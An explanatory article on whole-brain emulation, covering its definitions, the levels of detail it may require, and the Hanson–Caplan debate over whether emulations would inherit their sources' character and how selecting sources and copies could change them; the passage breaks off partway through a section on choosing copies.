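# Whole-brain emulations: which human traits they would inherit and how fast they could run

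## What a whole-brain emulation is and what it assumes

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces the brain's internal workings in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Science fiction usually calls this uploading. Nobody has emulated a human brain. The subject so far consists of theory, maps and models of animal brains, and a long argument about whether a human emulation would remember what its source (the person whose brain was scanned) remembered, want what she wanted, think faster than she did, or have any experience at all. Much of that argument uses the terms that Sandberg and Bostrom set out in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), after a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

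Neurons are the cells that carry most of the brain's fast signalling. Each one collects signals from others and, when the combined signal is strong enough, fires a spike, an electrical pulse that runs along a thin fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. Biologists have had one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986. The largest piece of human brain scanned finely enough to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, roughly 0.00007% of the whole. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts only 104 fully proofread neurons among the roughly 16,000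 cells identified in that piece.

Emulating a brain would take three steps: scanning it, interpreting the images and running the resulting model. Current scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software then has to correct distortions in the images, trace each fibre from slice to slice, find the synapses, sort the cells into types and estimate quantities that the images don't show directly, such as the strength of each synapse. Running the model means computing how the state of every modelled part changes from moment to moment. The emulation would also need a body and surroundings, real or virtual, because people cut off from sensation and movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within days.

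Zanichelli and colleagues add recordings from the living brain to this outline. A wiring map doesn't settle how readily each cell fires or how strong each synapse is, and recordings help to determine these properties. Researchers can hope to get a wiring map and recordings from the same worm or young fish, but mostly not from the same mammal. Mapping a dead brain mainly takes time and money, and cost estimates are falling. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the 2025 report's authors, estimates that a complete mouse map would take about five years and $100 million, compared with up to 17 years and more than $7 billion in a 2023 estimate. Recording every neuron in a live mammal, however, runs into physical limits. The makers of a human emulation would therefore have to infer most of its functional detail from structure, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

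### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that lets one machine run software written for another by imitating that other machine's low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom carry the idea over to brains with a short piece of mathematics. Write x(t) for the complete state of a brain at time t: every voltage, every synaptic strength, whatever turns out to matter. At each small time step the state changes by a rule f, which also takes in the inputs I from the senses, and a second rule g turns the state into outputs O, such as movements and speech:

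x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain if F also matches f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Relabelling is needed because a computer stores a voltage as a string of bits. This doesn't affect the match as long as each brain state has exactly one counterpart in the model.

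Two pocket calculators can both answer 7 × 8 with 56, one by multiplying and the other by looking up the answer in a stored table. They give the same answer to every problem in the table, but only the one that multiplies can answer problems outside it.

Zanichelli and colleagues, who adopt the 2008 distinction, make the same point with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, so many different internal states could have produced the same pages. This matters for inherited traits because people want to know what an emulation would do in situations its source never met. Agreement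 in f provides a basis for predicting this, but agreement on past outputs provides little.

Recordings of brain activity are much richer than a diary, but a model trained on them could fit the data closely and still be a simulation rather than an emulation, because several different rules F can fit the same recordings. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train such a model on brain data that scientists would collect over five years.

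People also use the word more loosely than the definition allows. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, the company Eon Systems uses "whole-brain emulation" for its model of a fruit fly's brain, which has 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections and drives a simulated body. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include the Eon scientist whose published fly model the company built on, would reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons. They also grade models on scales that run from pure simulation to emulation. A model at the emulation end has a complete and verified connectome, synapses that grow and disappear with experience, and several interacting systems of neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. When they graded the existing models of worm, fish, fly, mouse and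 human brains, none scored highly on every scale.

No model of a brain could meet the strict definition for long. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until two runs have nothing in common, and even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer criterion, under which the model's error must stay smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation that meets this criterion behaves in a way the original person might have behaved, given that noise, but it doesn't have to match what she actually says or does on a particular day.

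The roadmap offers this criterion tentatively, in a footnote, and it doesn't account for errors that build up over time. Random noise tends to average out, but an error that always points the same way accumulates. If a learning rule made synapses stronger by one part in a thousand too much each day, the error would be too small to detect against the noise on any given day, but it would double their strength in about two years. A model that passes the test over an hour can therefore fail it over a decade, and claims about lasting character require accuracy over the longer period.

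Another problem is that a scan of fixed tissue shows structure but not activity, so the emulation would start without anything the brain held only as a pattern of ongoing firing. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this would probably cause amnesia for the time just before the scan. They don't expect the person to lose other memories, and they point to people who recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity had stopped.

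### Degrees of success

An emulation could succeed in part. Sandberg and Bostrom arrange the possibilities as a ladder:

| Rung | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of all the objects in a brain at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b. Complete scan | A three-dimensional scan of a whole brain at high resolution |
| 2. Brain database | A combination of scan and parts list that covers the brain object by object |
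| 3. Functional emulation | Activity of the same general kind as a brain's, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5. Individual emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain's than to any other's, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a. Social-role emulation | Ability to fill a social role, such as a job; in the limit, people who knew the source cannot tell the two apart |
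| 6b. Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the source's |
| 6c. Personal-identity emulation | The emulation continues the source, as the same person or as a surviving successor |

The claim that emulations would inherit their sources' traits is about individual emulations, which reproduce a particular person. A species-generic emulation would behave like a normal human and have the traits that nearly all humans share, but it wouldn't resemble anyone in particular. Reproducing one woman's temper, grudges and knowledge of French would require an individual emulation. Consciousness is what defines a mind emulation, and it is separate from resemblance to a particular person. An individual emulation might have all its source's habits and prejudices but no conscious experience, while a species-generic one might be conscious.

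The individual rung requires only that the emulation be closer to its source than to anyone else. Other people are very different from the source, so a model with her memories but much flatter moods could qualify. Judging whether an emulation would keep its source's character takes a finer measure, trait by trait. The limiting case of the social-role rung comes nearer to this, since old friends might well notice the flat moods. A cruder test is possible with animals, where researchers could train one before the scan and check whether the emulation still gives the trained response.

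The technical literature does not explore any of this in depth. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside all three parts of rung 6 as poorly understood, and say it is not obvious how far success on rungs 4 and 5 would bring them about. Zanichelli and colleagues say they do not address consciousness or the preservation of personality. Philosophers have examined the mind rung more closely. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), for example, distinguishes simulating a brain, realizing its organisation and duplicating its biology. It argues that consciousness depends on whether the machine's own physical dynamics have the relevant organisation, so simulation is not enough and duplication is not necessary.

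Whether the emulation would be the same person as its source is a third question, separate from those of character and consciousness. In a 2009 talk described in Playboy's *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether an uploaded system would be conscious and, separately, whether it would be him, since being conscious "as someone else entirely" would be of little use to the person who paid for the upload. He thought that replacing a brain neuron by neuron, with the person awake throughout, was the safest way to preserve identity, but he also suggested that rebuilding someone after death might be no worse than falling asleep and waking up. The emulation's own opinion will not settle the question. A respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, observed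 that a faithful emulation of someone who believed in survival by emulation would keep that belief simply because it was faithful. A faithful emulation of a sceptic would likewise remain sceptical. Copies make the question harder, since two emulations from one scan would have an equal claim to be the source. An emulation could still inherit the source's traits, such as her temper, even if it were not the same person.

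### How much detail, and whether there is a place to stop

To describe how finely a model might have to represent a brain to reach the individual rung, the roadmap uses a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala introduced at the workshop. Levels 1 to 3 leave out individual spikes and represent abstract information processing, whole brain regions, or populations of neurons by their average activity. Level 4 is a spiking network, in which each neuron fires its own spikes and each synapse has its own changing state. Level 5, electrophysiology, adds ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane), currents and voltages, and usually divides each neuron into many compartments. Level 6, the metabolome, adds the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules in each compartment. Level 7 adds proteins and gene activity, level 8 adds the states of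 protein complexes, and level 9 adds their location within the cell. Level 10 represents single molecules, and level 11 represents quantum interactions.

A modeller at level 1 needs hardly any data but would have to understand how thought works. Further down the scale, the modeller needs less of that understanding but more data and computing power. Level 10 would require only ordinary mechanics, along with the position of every molecule and far more computing power than anyone has.

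An informal poll at the workshop put the necessary level between 4 and 6. Two participants were more optimistic about high-level models, and two thought that early emulations might need elements from levels 8 or 9, although mature ones could work with 4 or 5. Fiala thought that level 4 is the minimum that could capture what is specific to one brain, and that a full account of ion channels, signalling inside cells and random release at synapses probably takes level 6 or deeper. Others thought that capturing individual properties requires at least level 5. The poll is weak evidence about brains because the workshop was small (the roadmap thanks thirteen participants by name, some of them philosophers) and drew people who took the project seriously.

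A later and more formal survey of neuroscientists, *What are memories made of?*, shows that little has been settled since. A majority agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details, a view that fits the middle of the 4–6 range. But the respondents reached no consensus on which feature or scale is critical, and a majority ruled out only detail at the level of atoms within molecules. Their median estimate of the chance that someone could extract memories from a preserved brain was 40%, with signs that respondents were split into two camps. They gave even odds of a worm emulation by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. According to the Asimov Press essay, which is more hopeful, it is plausible that its readers will live to see a human emulation.

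The choice of level depends on a condition that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that large-scale behaviour can be predicted without modelling everything below some level of detail. The idea comes from physics. In a laser, something like 10²³ atoms interact with light, far too many to solve the equations for all of them. But as the laser switches on, the light wave starts to change much more slowly than the atoms do, so the atoms adjust to it almost at once. Physicists can then eliminate the atoms and keep an equation for the light alone. Turbulent water lacks this separation because large eddies break up into smaller and smaller ones, with eddies of every size and speed in between. An exact prediction of the large eddies therefore requires modelling the small ones too.

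The brain may have a gap between scales, meaning a level below which a model can leave out the details without changing the result. The gap could be at the synapse, where a simple rule for how strength changes could replace the detailed chemistry. It could also be one level lower, where modellers could track concentrations of molecules instead of individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom think the gap is less likely to be above the neuron, at the level of small columns of cortex. If there is no gap above the level of atoms, emulation is impossible in practice, because any model practical to run would leave out something that changes the result.

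Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances do sometimes affect behaviour. This is evidence only against emulations that model the brain more coarsely than individual neurons. It does not tell us whether a simple rule could replace the chemistry inside a neuron. Nor does it show that character depends on single cells, since a disturbance that changes one close decision may leave the overall pattern of decisions unchanged.

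A PC can run Nintendo games by copying the console's operations on bits and ignoring its original circuits, an example given in the Carboncopies Foundation's workshop notice *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* (2020). This works because engineers built the console so that small variations in voltage would not affect the bits. Nobody designed the brain to have a level below which details can be ignored, so the comparison is weaker than it seems. The brain may have such a level anyway, as lasers do, but researchers will have to find it by modelling a well-studied piece of tissue, such as the retina, at several levels and seeing where extra detail stops making a difference. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as open and strictly empirical.

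### The roadmap's assumptions

Sandberg and Bostrom list several things that must be true for emulation to work, including scale separation.

Whole-brain emulation assumes that brain activity is computable, meaning that a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) could calculate it, or at least that any uncomputable part has no relevant effect on behaviour. Noise limits how much precision a brain can use, which answers the most common objection to computability, that brains are analogue and computers digital. A number with M bits represents a continuous signal with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2ᴹ) decibels, or six decibels per bit. Electrical recordings from brain tissue commonly show swings of millivolts over background noise of tens of microvolts, a ratio of about a hundred to one, or 40 decibels, which seven bits can represent. This does not prove that brains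 are computable, and it leaves open whether the computation is practical.

The next assumption, which the roadmap calls non-organicism, is that a brain can be emulated without understanding the whole of it. A complete list of its parts and the local rules for how they change should be enough. For example, if synchronised rhythms turn out to matter for perception, a correct model of the neurons will produce them even if its makers don't know what they are for. However, the roadmap adds that researchers must know enough about function to decide which data to collect and to recognise when a model has gone wrong.

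Scientists must be able to understand the brain's parts well enough to model them accurately at the chosen level of detail. In 2008 neuroscientists knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and were still finding new ones. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would very likely need some that nobody had yet discovered. It must also be possible to build a computer that can run the simulation, and how hard that is depends almost entirely on the level of detail.

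Meeting one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. Anyone who doubts that level 4 is enough can go down to level 6 or 8, where scale separation is more likely to hold, but then there are more kinds of parts to understand, more to compute and more for the scan to detect. The 2008 list doesn't include that last requirement separately. Sandberg later added it as "detectability", in a passage quoted in *Sims and Vulnerability*, a paper on the ethics of emulated minds. It belongs on the list because electron microscopes show the shape of synapses well but reveal very little about which molecules they contain.

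Brain-centredness is the assumption that accurate behaviour requires the brain and some parts of the body, but not all of it. The spinal cord complicates this because it learns, and it holds some of a person's trained control over her movements. An emulated brain with a generic cord might be nearly paralysed for months of subjective time (time measured by the emulation's own activity) while the two adapted to each other. Sandberg and Bostrom do not think this threatens identity, because people with spinal injuries remain who they were. Scanning the cord as well would add almost no work. Hormones and other chemical signals from the body are harder to supply, and they affect mood more directly.

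The last assumption is multiple realizability, the thesis that different physical systems can have the same mental state. Only the mind rung depends on it. Physicalism, the view that everything about the mind depends on the physical, is convenient for the project but not necessary, because some non-physicalist theories would also allow an emulation to be conscious. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and reviving humans, describes a split even among people who hope to benefit. Some think the right computation is enough for first-person experience, while others think the parts must act on one another as they do in a brain, perhaps on special hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom find no need for any strong metaphysical assumption up to the social-role rung. Someone who is certain that no computer could feel anything can therefore still ask whether an emulation would behave with its source's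 patience or bad temper, and expect the answer to come from neuroscience.

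## The view that an emulation would keep its source's character

The economist Robin Hanson argues that an emulation would keep almost everything about its source's mind, including her patience or bad temper. He made the case first in an essay, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and later in a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), which forecasts how emulations, or "ems", would work, trade, marry and retire. He bases these forecasts on findings about people from economics, psychology and other sciences. Those findings apply to emulations only if emulations have human psychology, so most of the forecasts lose their support if Hanson is wrong about inherited character.

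Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, starts from much the same premise in his 2021 essays on digital people. He asks readers to imagine a computer version of themselves that responds to virtual hunger, virtual weather and a virtual inbox just as they would.

### From copied structure to copied dispositions

Patience is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. A patient woman is still patient when she is asleep. Something about her must therefore last from one occasion to the next and explain why she waits calmly each time.

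According to the argument, a person's character lasts because of the structure of her brain, meaning which neurons connect to which, how strong the connections are and how each cell responds to its inputs. An individual emulation has the same structure, and its parts change by the same local rules. It would therefore respond as she would in the same circumstances, even ones that neither has met before, so it would be patient whenever she would have been. Nobody has to know which synapses make her patient. The emulation would also inherit her fear of dogs, her habit of interrupting and an old grudge against her sister, whether or not anyone wanted them.

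Hanson's 1994 version already relies on the assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom later called non-organicism. The researchers he imagines don't know how the brain is organised overall, but they have good enough models of its small units, which might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells. He compares copying a brain this way to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer. Programmers can port a program without understanding it, as long as they understand the language it is written in.

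Hanson makes a similar comparison in John Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, saying that engineers would need to know only how each type of brain cell processes signals. A program moved in this way keeps its bugs because the people moving it can't tell them from the features. When Horgan asked where artificial minds would get their desires, Hanson answered that emulations would inherit theirs from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans". Spaghetti code is so tangled that changing one part can disrupt many others. Hanson expects emulations to have mostly the same range of desires as people, including those that no longer serve any purpose.

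### What would carry over

Memories are the clearest example of what an emulation would inherit. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson said that someone would have to convince a new emulation that it was the emulation, because it would remember being the human just before the scan. Skills would come with the memories, and Hanson's economic analysis depends on this. For example, an employer could train one lawyer and then make any number of copies, each ready to start work immediately.

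Hanson describes an emulation as having the same mental habits and styles as the human it came from. He also expects its character to change with age as a person's does, so that older emulations would be more trusting, agreeable and conscientious than younger ones, and would lie less. For that to happen, the model would have to stay accurate for the decades that a character takes to mature.

Hanson points out that copying would transmit moral commitments far more dependably than human parents do. He thought the desire to have children might be the hardest value to change, even though early emulations would probably have no way to make a baby's brain. Personal attachments could become painful, because if the argument is right, a copy would love the original's spouse as much as the original does. Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied on the understanding that she keeps her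 spouse, job and possessions, while the copy starts with none of them.

The drives for status and company would survive too. Hanson says in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that emulations are "psychologically human", so they would deal with hierarchy, group divisions and coalition politics very much as people do. He expects continuing demand for sex and romantic partnership, although emulations would reproduce by copying.

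Emulations would also get tired. In a passage of his book quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Hanson writes that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% per minute of work, and that rest restores about 1% per minute. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by about 6%, which takes six minutes of rest to recover, and Hanson concludes that emulations would need to spend about a tenth of their working day on breaks. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the review, adds that they would probably need sleep, since the brain is built to need it.

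The same reasoning covers systematic errors of judgment, such as overconfidence and present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards and so put off saving money and doing dull work. Nobody could point to either tendency in a scan, but the argument implies that if it lasts in the person, it would last in the emulation. Two of Hanson's forecasts presuppose failings of this general kind. He expects working emulations to be wary of unfamiliar virtual worlds, which might be so engrossing that the emulations never go back to work. Only beings with imperfect self-control face that danger. He also expects copies of the same person to favour one another so strongly that their society would need strict policies against nepotism.

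A programmer who underestimates every project by 30% shows the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their own projects to take less time than they do. She plans 70 days for a project that will really take her 100. Her emulation plans as she would. If it runs at a speed factor of 1,000 (a thousand seconds of brain time for every second on the clock), and the project consists entirely of thinking and writing code, so that it never has to wait for the outside world, it promises the work in 1 hour and 41 minutes and takes 2 hours and 24 minutes, finishing 43 minutes late. Running faster divides the estimate and the true duration by the same number, so their ratio stays at 0.7. In a calendar year, the emulation can make this error about 3,650 times, compared with three or four times for the programmer.

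A faster emulation would gain more experience per calendar year, but it wouldn't gain any more from each project. If twenty years of missed deadlines didn't teach the source to estimate accurately, the same number of missed deadlines in a week probably wouldn't teach the emulation. Because the bias is stable, customers could easily correct for it by multiplying every estimate by 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

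Limits on thinking would carry over in the same way as errors. People can keep only a handful of items in working memory, the store that holds a phone number while they dial it. An emulation would have the same limit even on a machine with enormous memory, because none of that memory would be connected to the modelled circuits. It would have to look things up, as people do. It would also forget names and faces as the modelled synapses changed, even if the computer stored a perfect record of every past state. Hanson expects emulations to keep audio-visual recordings of their lives, which would be much less useful to beings who remembered everything. He also thinks their minds would become inflexible with experience, as other complex systems do once they have adapted to a particular environment. In his view, they could no longer compete with younger emulations after a few subjective centuries,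 though no human has lived long enough to test this.

An emulation is less likely to keep traits that depend on the body. Hanson noted in 1994 that people often reveal a lie through unconscious facial expressions, and that an emulation might have more conscious control over its artificial face. An emulation of a bad liar could therefore lie well even if the modelled brain had not changed.

An emulation could inherit its source's character and still lead an unfamiliar life. Hanson forecasts in *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), a book chapter, that emulations' lives might differ from ours as much as ours differ from those of farmers. He expects emulations to base their identity less on individual personality and more on belonging to a particular team. A farmer's daughter who moves to a city also lives very differently from her parents, though she has much the same kind of brain.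 So even if emulations behaved unlike any living person, that would not show that they had lost their sources' characters. Testing whether they had would require comparing an emulation with its source in the same circumstances.

### Why a mind might be easier to copy than to improve

Hanson thinks that engineers will be able to copy minds long before they can redesign them. Copying requires knowing the parts, but removing the planning fallacy from the programmer's emulation would require knowing how millions of parts together produce a plan, and what else those parts do. In the io9 interview he describes the mind as "a vast storehouse of tricks" and denies that a few general algorithms could replace them. Success at even simple-looking tasks depends on many small things going right, so most changes would do harm. He argued in 1994 that brains evolved largely by adding new systems around old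 ones that stayed unchanged.

Hanson allows for "tweaks", small adjustments that people could find without understanding the whole brain. Alexander explains in his review that many of these would resemble psychiatric drugs, except that engineers could apply them to a single region of the brain and ignore side effects on the body. Hanson assumes in his wage forecast that about 1,000 useful tweaks would be available.

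Some odd human traits might also survive because they are useful. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that breaks make even motivated workers more productive, that a wandering mind finds problems and opportunities outside the immediate task, and that love and sex help people form and maintain relationships. He expects people to repair and repurpose such traits rather than discard them. This is a good reason to expect daydreaming to survive, but it doesn't apply to the planning fallacy if that does more harm than good, so there Hanson has to rely on complexity alone.

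Several readers doubt that the brain's complexity would be enough to keep emulations like their sources. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) counts the claim that human-level intelligence is hard to understand among the book's most uncertain assumptions. Tom West, commenting on a review at Econlib (2016), suggested that the makers of emulations would keep the intellect and suppress self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a self-awareness part of the brain that could be removed while the rest kept working. West agreed, but he could not imagine anyone building an emulation without first understanding every component far better, especially with an unlimited supply of emulations to experiment on. The philosopher David Chalmers also expects more than tweaks, and in *Mind Uploading* (2014) he describes loading a scanned brain into a computer and then enhancing the resulting processes.

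Hanson's view of the mind as a store of tricks also led him to expect slow progress in artificial intelligence. He told io9 that machines would need two to four centuries to match people in most areas, and the field has since moved much faster. This counts against his estimate of how hard intelligence is to build, but less against his claim about copying, because engineers can duplicate a large trained neural network exactly while understanding little of how it works.

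A stronger objection is that suppressing a trait takes far less understanding than redesigning one. Slate Star Codex notes that a high enough dose of Paxil, an antidepressant, can already remove most of a person's sexual desire. Complexity may therefore preserve the planning fallacy, which no drug is known to cure, but do little to preserve a drive that a crude chemical change can reduce.

### What is true by definition

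Hanson told io9 that if the scan and the cell models are good enough, the whole model "must have the same input-output behavior ...". This is true by definition, because "good enough" here means good enough to produce that behaviour. An individual emulation would likewise inherit most of its source's memories by definition. It is a separate, factual question whether any scan and model that people can actually make will reach the individual-emulation level on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale.

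The definition also guarantees less than Hanson claims, since an emulation could meet it and still have a noticeably different temper from its source. A small working memory, a wish for company and some tendency to plan too optimistically are safer predictions, because even a species-generic emulation would have them. It would not have the programmer's own figure of 30%. Predicting that emulations will have human failings therefore requires a weaker premise than predicting that they will have one particular woman's failings.

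In the 1994 essay, Hanson gives two reasons for expecting good enough models of the brain's parts to exist. One is that ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, so each small region has a limited number of states and only its surroundings affect it directly. This suggests that a local model exists at some level of detail, but not necessarily that of synapses or cells.

The other reason is that brain states are stable against small disturbances. People keep their characters through fevers, coffee and sleepless nights. But those disturbances are temporary, while an error in a model would persist. Paxil can change what a person wants for as long as they take it, without rewiring their brain to match someone else's. An emulation with a constant error of similar size in its model of serotonin, the neuromodulator that Paxil affects, might differ from its source in the same way. Hanson's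 hopes for tweaks therefore conflict with his confidence in copying, because the more traits engineers can shift by adjusting a single chemical, the more they can get wrong by measuring it badly.

Hanson expected that most of the early models that weren't quite good enough would go mad or attempt suicide, and he gave the hormonal regulation of emotions as an example of a detail they might get wrong. Such failures would be obvious, but a milder error might not be. Healthy people differ greatly in temperament, so a brain can work well at many different settings, and a model with one setting slightly wrong might be a sane and productive person who was colder or calmer than the source. An employer who wanted a good contract lawyer would have no reason to reject it. Commercial success would therefore be poor evidence of inherited character. Better evidence would come from the source's friends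 or from psychological tests she took before the scan.

### Whether Hanson assumes that emulations are people

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, wrote the Econlib review on which West commented. He accuses Hanson of claiming to avoid the philosophy of mind while tacitly assuming that "Ems are just as human as you or me". He bases this on the book's emphasis, estimating in a later summary that about 2% of it concerns the lives of biological humans, whereas a truly agnostic author would have given them about half. Hanson even calls ems the reader's "descendants", a word Caplan thinks almost everyone else would keep for biological humans.

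In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that these are complaints about language and emphasis. He says he applies the human sciences to emulations on every page, and that the book would be unreadable if he replaced "people" each time with a phrase disclaiming any philosophical commitment. As for emphasis, he says very little happens to biological humans in the period he describes. Caplan finds this bizarre. His rejoinder, Bet On It's *The Age of Em*, points out that biological humans become fabulously rich almost overnight in Hanson's own scenario, and says neglecting them makes sense only if emulations are literally conscious. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson traces the dispute to Caplan's belief that robots can't be conscious.

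Caplan has a fair point about whose lives the book treats as important, but whether an emulation would inherit its source's character is a separate question from whether it would be conscious. Hanson distinguished the two questions in 1994. He accepted that some people would doubt that an upload felt anything, and insisted only that it would act as if it did.

Caplan's other main objection, that employers would mostly copy docile, robot-like workaholics, depends on emulations inheriting their source's character. Employers would gain nothing by choosing docile people to scan unless the copies were docile too.

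## The view that emulations would start human and then change

Perfect copying would determine only what an emulation is like when it starts running. Hanson expects emulations to inherit nearly everything from their sources, but he also expects the population of emulations to become quite unlike the human population. Much of his 1994 essay is about how this would happen. He thought the values of a few capable people willing to work for the lowest wages would soon become the most common, because those people would be copied most.

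In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, a faithful copy has the source's state x(t) at the time of the scan and the same rule f for how that state changes. The people who run emulations could still choose whose brains to scan, choose which copies to save and copy again, edit the rule, or let an emulation run until it had lived far longer than any human. Choosing sources and copies takes no neuroscience beyond what the first emulation required, because an employer can tell good workers from bad ones without knowing anything about their brains. Editing the rule requires new research into what each change does to a mind.

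### Choosing whom to scan

In the chapter summaries for *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes an economy in which most wages go to copies of about 1,000 people. In a world of 8 billion, that is one person in eight million. If the scanners choose by a single trait that follows a normal distribution, the cut-off lies about 5.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the average person chosen is at about 5.3. On a scale like IQ, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that average would be about 180.

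However, the scanners see only test scores, not the trait itself. If the two have a correlation of r, the chosen people's average lead on the trait is only r times their lead on the test. For the best hiring tests and performance at work, r is roughly 0.5. At that correlation, an average score 5.3 standard deviations above the mean goes with an average trait level only 2.7 above it. On the IQ-like scale, the average drops from 180 to 140, a level that about one person in 260 reaches. The rest of their lead on the test comes from errors that happened to favour them.

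Selecting for several qualities at once reduces the gain in each. If employers rank people by the sum of four independent traits, that sum has a standard deviation of √4, or 2, so the chosen people's total is about 10.7 above the mean, or 2.7 per trait. With r = 0.5 this falls to 1.3 per trait, a level that about one person in eleven reaches. Hanson lists more than four qualities that the emulation economy would favour. He expects emulations to be smart, gritty, mindful, extraverted, conscientious, agreeable and calm, and also married, religious and early risers.

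The pool would also be smaller than 8 billion at first, because most people would refuse a scan that destroyed the brain. With a million volunteers, the top 1,000 would be at least 3.1 standard deviations above the mean and 3.4 above it on average, before any allowance for a poor test. Even these figures assume that the bell curve holds far from the mean, where there are few people to check it on.

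Caplan first objected in his Econlib review that employers would mostly copy docile, "robot-like" workaholics. Caplan (2016) later explained his reasoning. He argues that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would at first choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in, and they could choose slavery. The only selfish reason not to enslave workers, he says, is that employers don't know how much each worker can do. An employer could find out by giving a few dozen copies of a worker life-or-death incentives, and could then demand the same output from all the other copies on pain of torture. He sees little reason for this to change later, because treating emulations well would cost more as their economy grew, and docile workers don't rebel. He concludes that most emulations would probably be "effectively slaves with little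 human personality". In another Econlib post he adds that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners spend nothing on frightening them into obedience.

Caplan argues on Econlib that Hanson's entire forecast depends on who gets emulated, and that no standard academic theory answers this question. If employers choose robot-like people, he argues, at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book are wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan judged them 80% wrong. But Hanson counted 63% from the same list of errors, and half of those errors came from Caplan's assumption that emulations would be literally robot-like and so would never disagree with one another or make excuses.

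Hanson accepts that emulations might be more submissive than today's workers. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, he points out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that historians still understand them by analogy with people today. He thinks the few hundred most productive people now alive are the best guide to emulations, and nobody motivates them with pain. He thinks threats are useful mainly for routine physical labour. Caplan counters that Stalin's nuclear scientists built the bomb while fearing execution if they failed. Hanson also argues that slavery would bring little profit when wages are low. If a free emulation earns barely more than its hardware costs to run, an owner who pays only for the hardware saves almost nothing.

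Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubts that owners would know as much about their workers as Caplan's argument requires. An owner who checked once a day would see a fast emulation once every three or four years of its life, about as often as shipowners in past centuries saw sailors who went on the longest voyages. Test runs on copies would reveal ability only if the later work resembled the test.

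Choosing whom to scan could make emulations more docile than people are now, but it could not by itself produce workers with little personality, because even the most docile person alive has friends, tastes and opinions. An employer who wants skill, stamina and good judgment as well as docility would also have to accept less of each trait. Making emulations robot-like would require further changes after the scan.

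### Choosing which copies to keep

Two copies of one saved state start out identical and diverge as they have different experiences. A child doesn't inherit what its parents learned, but an operator can save an emulation at any moment and copy it with everything it has learned. Selection among copies can therefore build on acquired differences as well as inborn ones.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how operators could give thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, test the results, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. They could shape motives in the same way. Copies of a saved state all start with the same loyalties, so operators could put some of them through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations to decide whether to trust the rest. They would replace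 each working copy with a fresh one after a limited time, so that its values had little time to change.

The gain from each round depends on how much the copies differ. The best of a thousand draws from a bell curve is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If a year of varied training made copies differ in diligence by a tenth as much as people do, the best of a thousand would be about a third of a human standard deviation above the average copy, which is hardly noticeable. Ten rounds would add up to 3.2 if the test were perfect and diligence kept responding to training. Nobody knows whether it would, and most human skills improve more slowly as practice continues.

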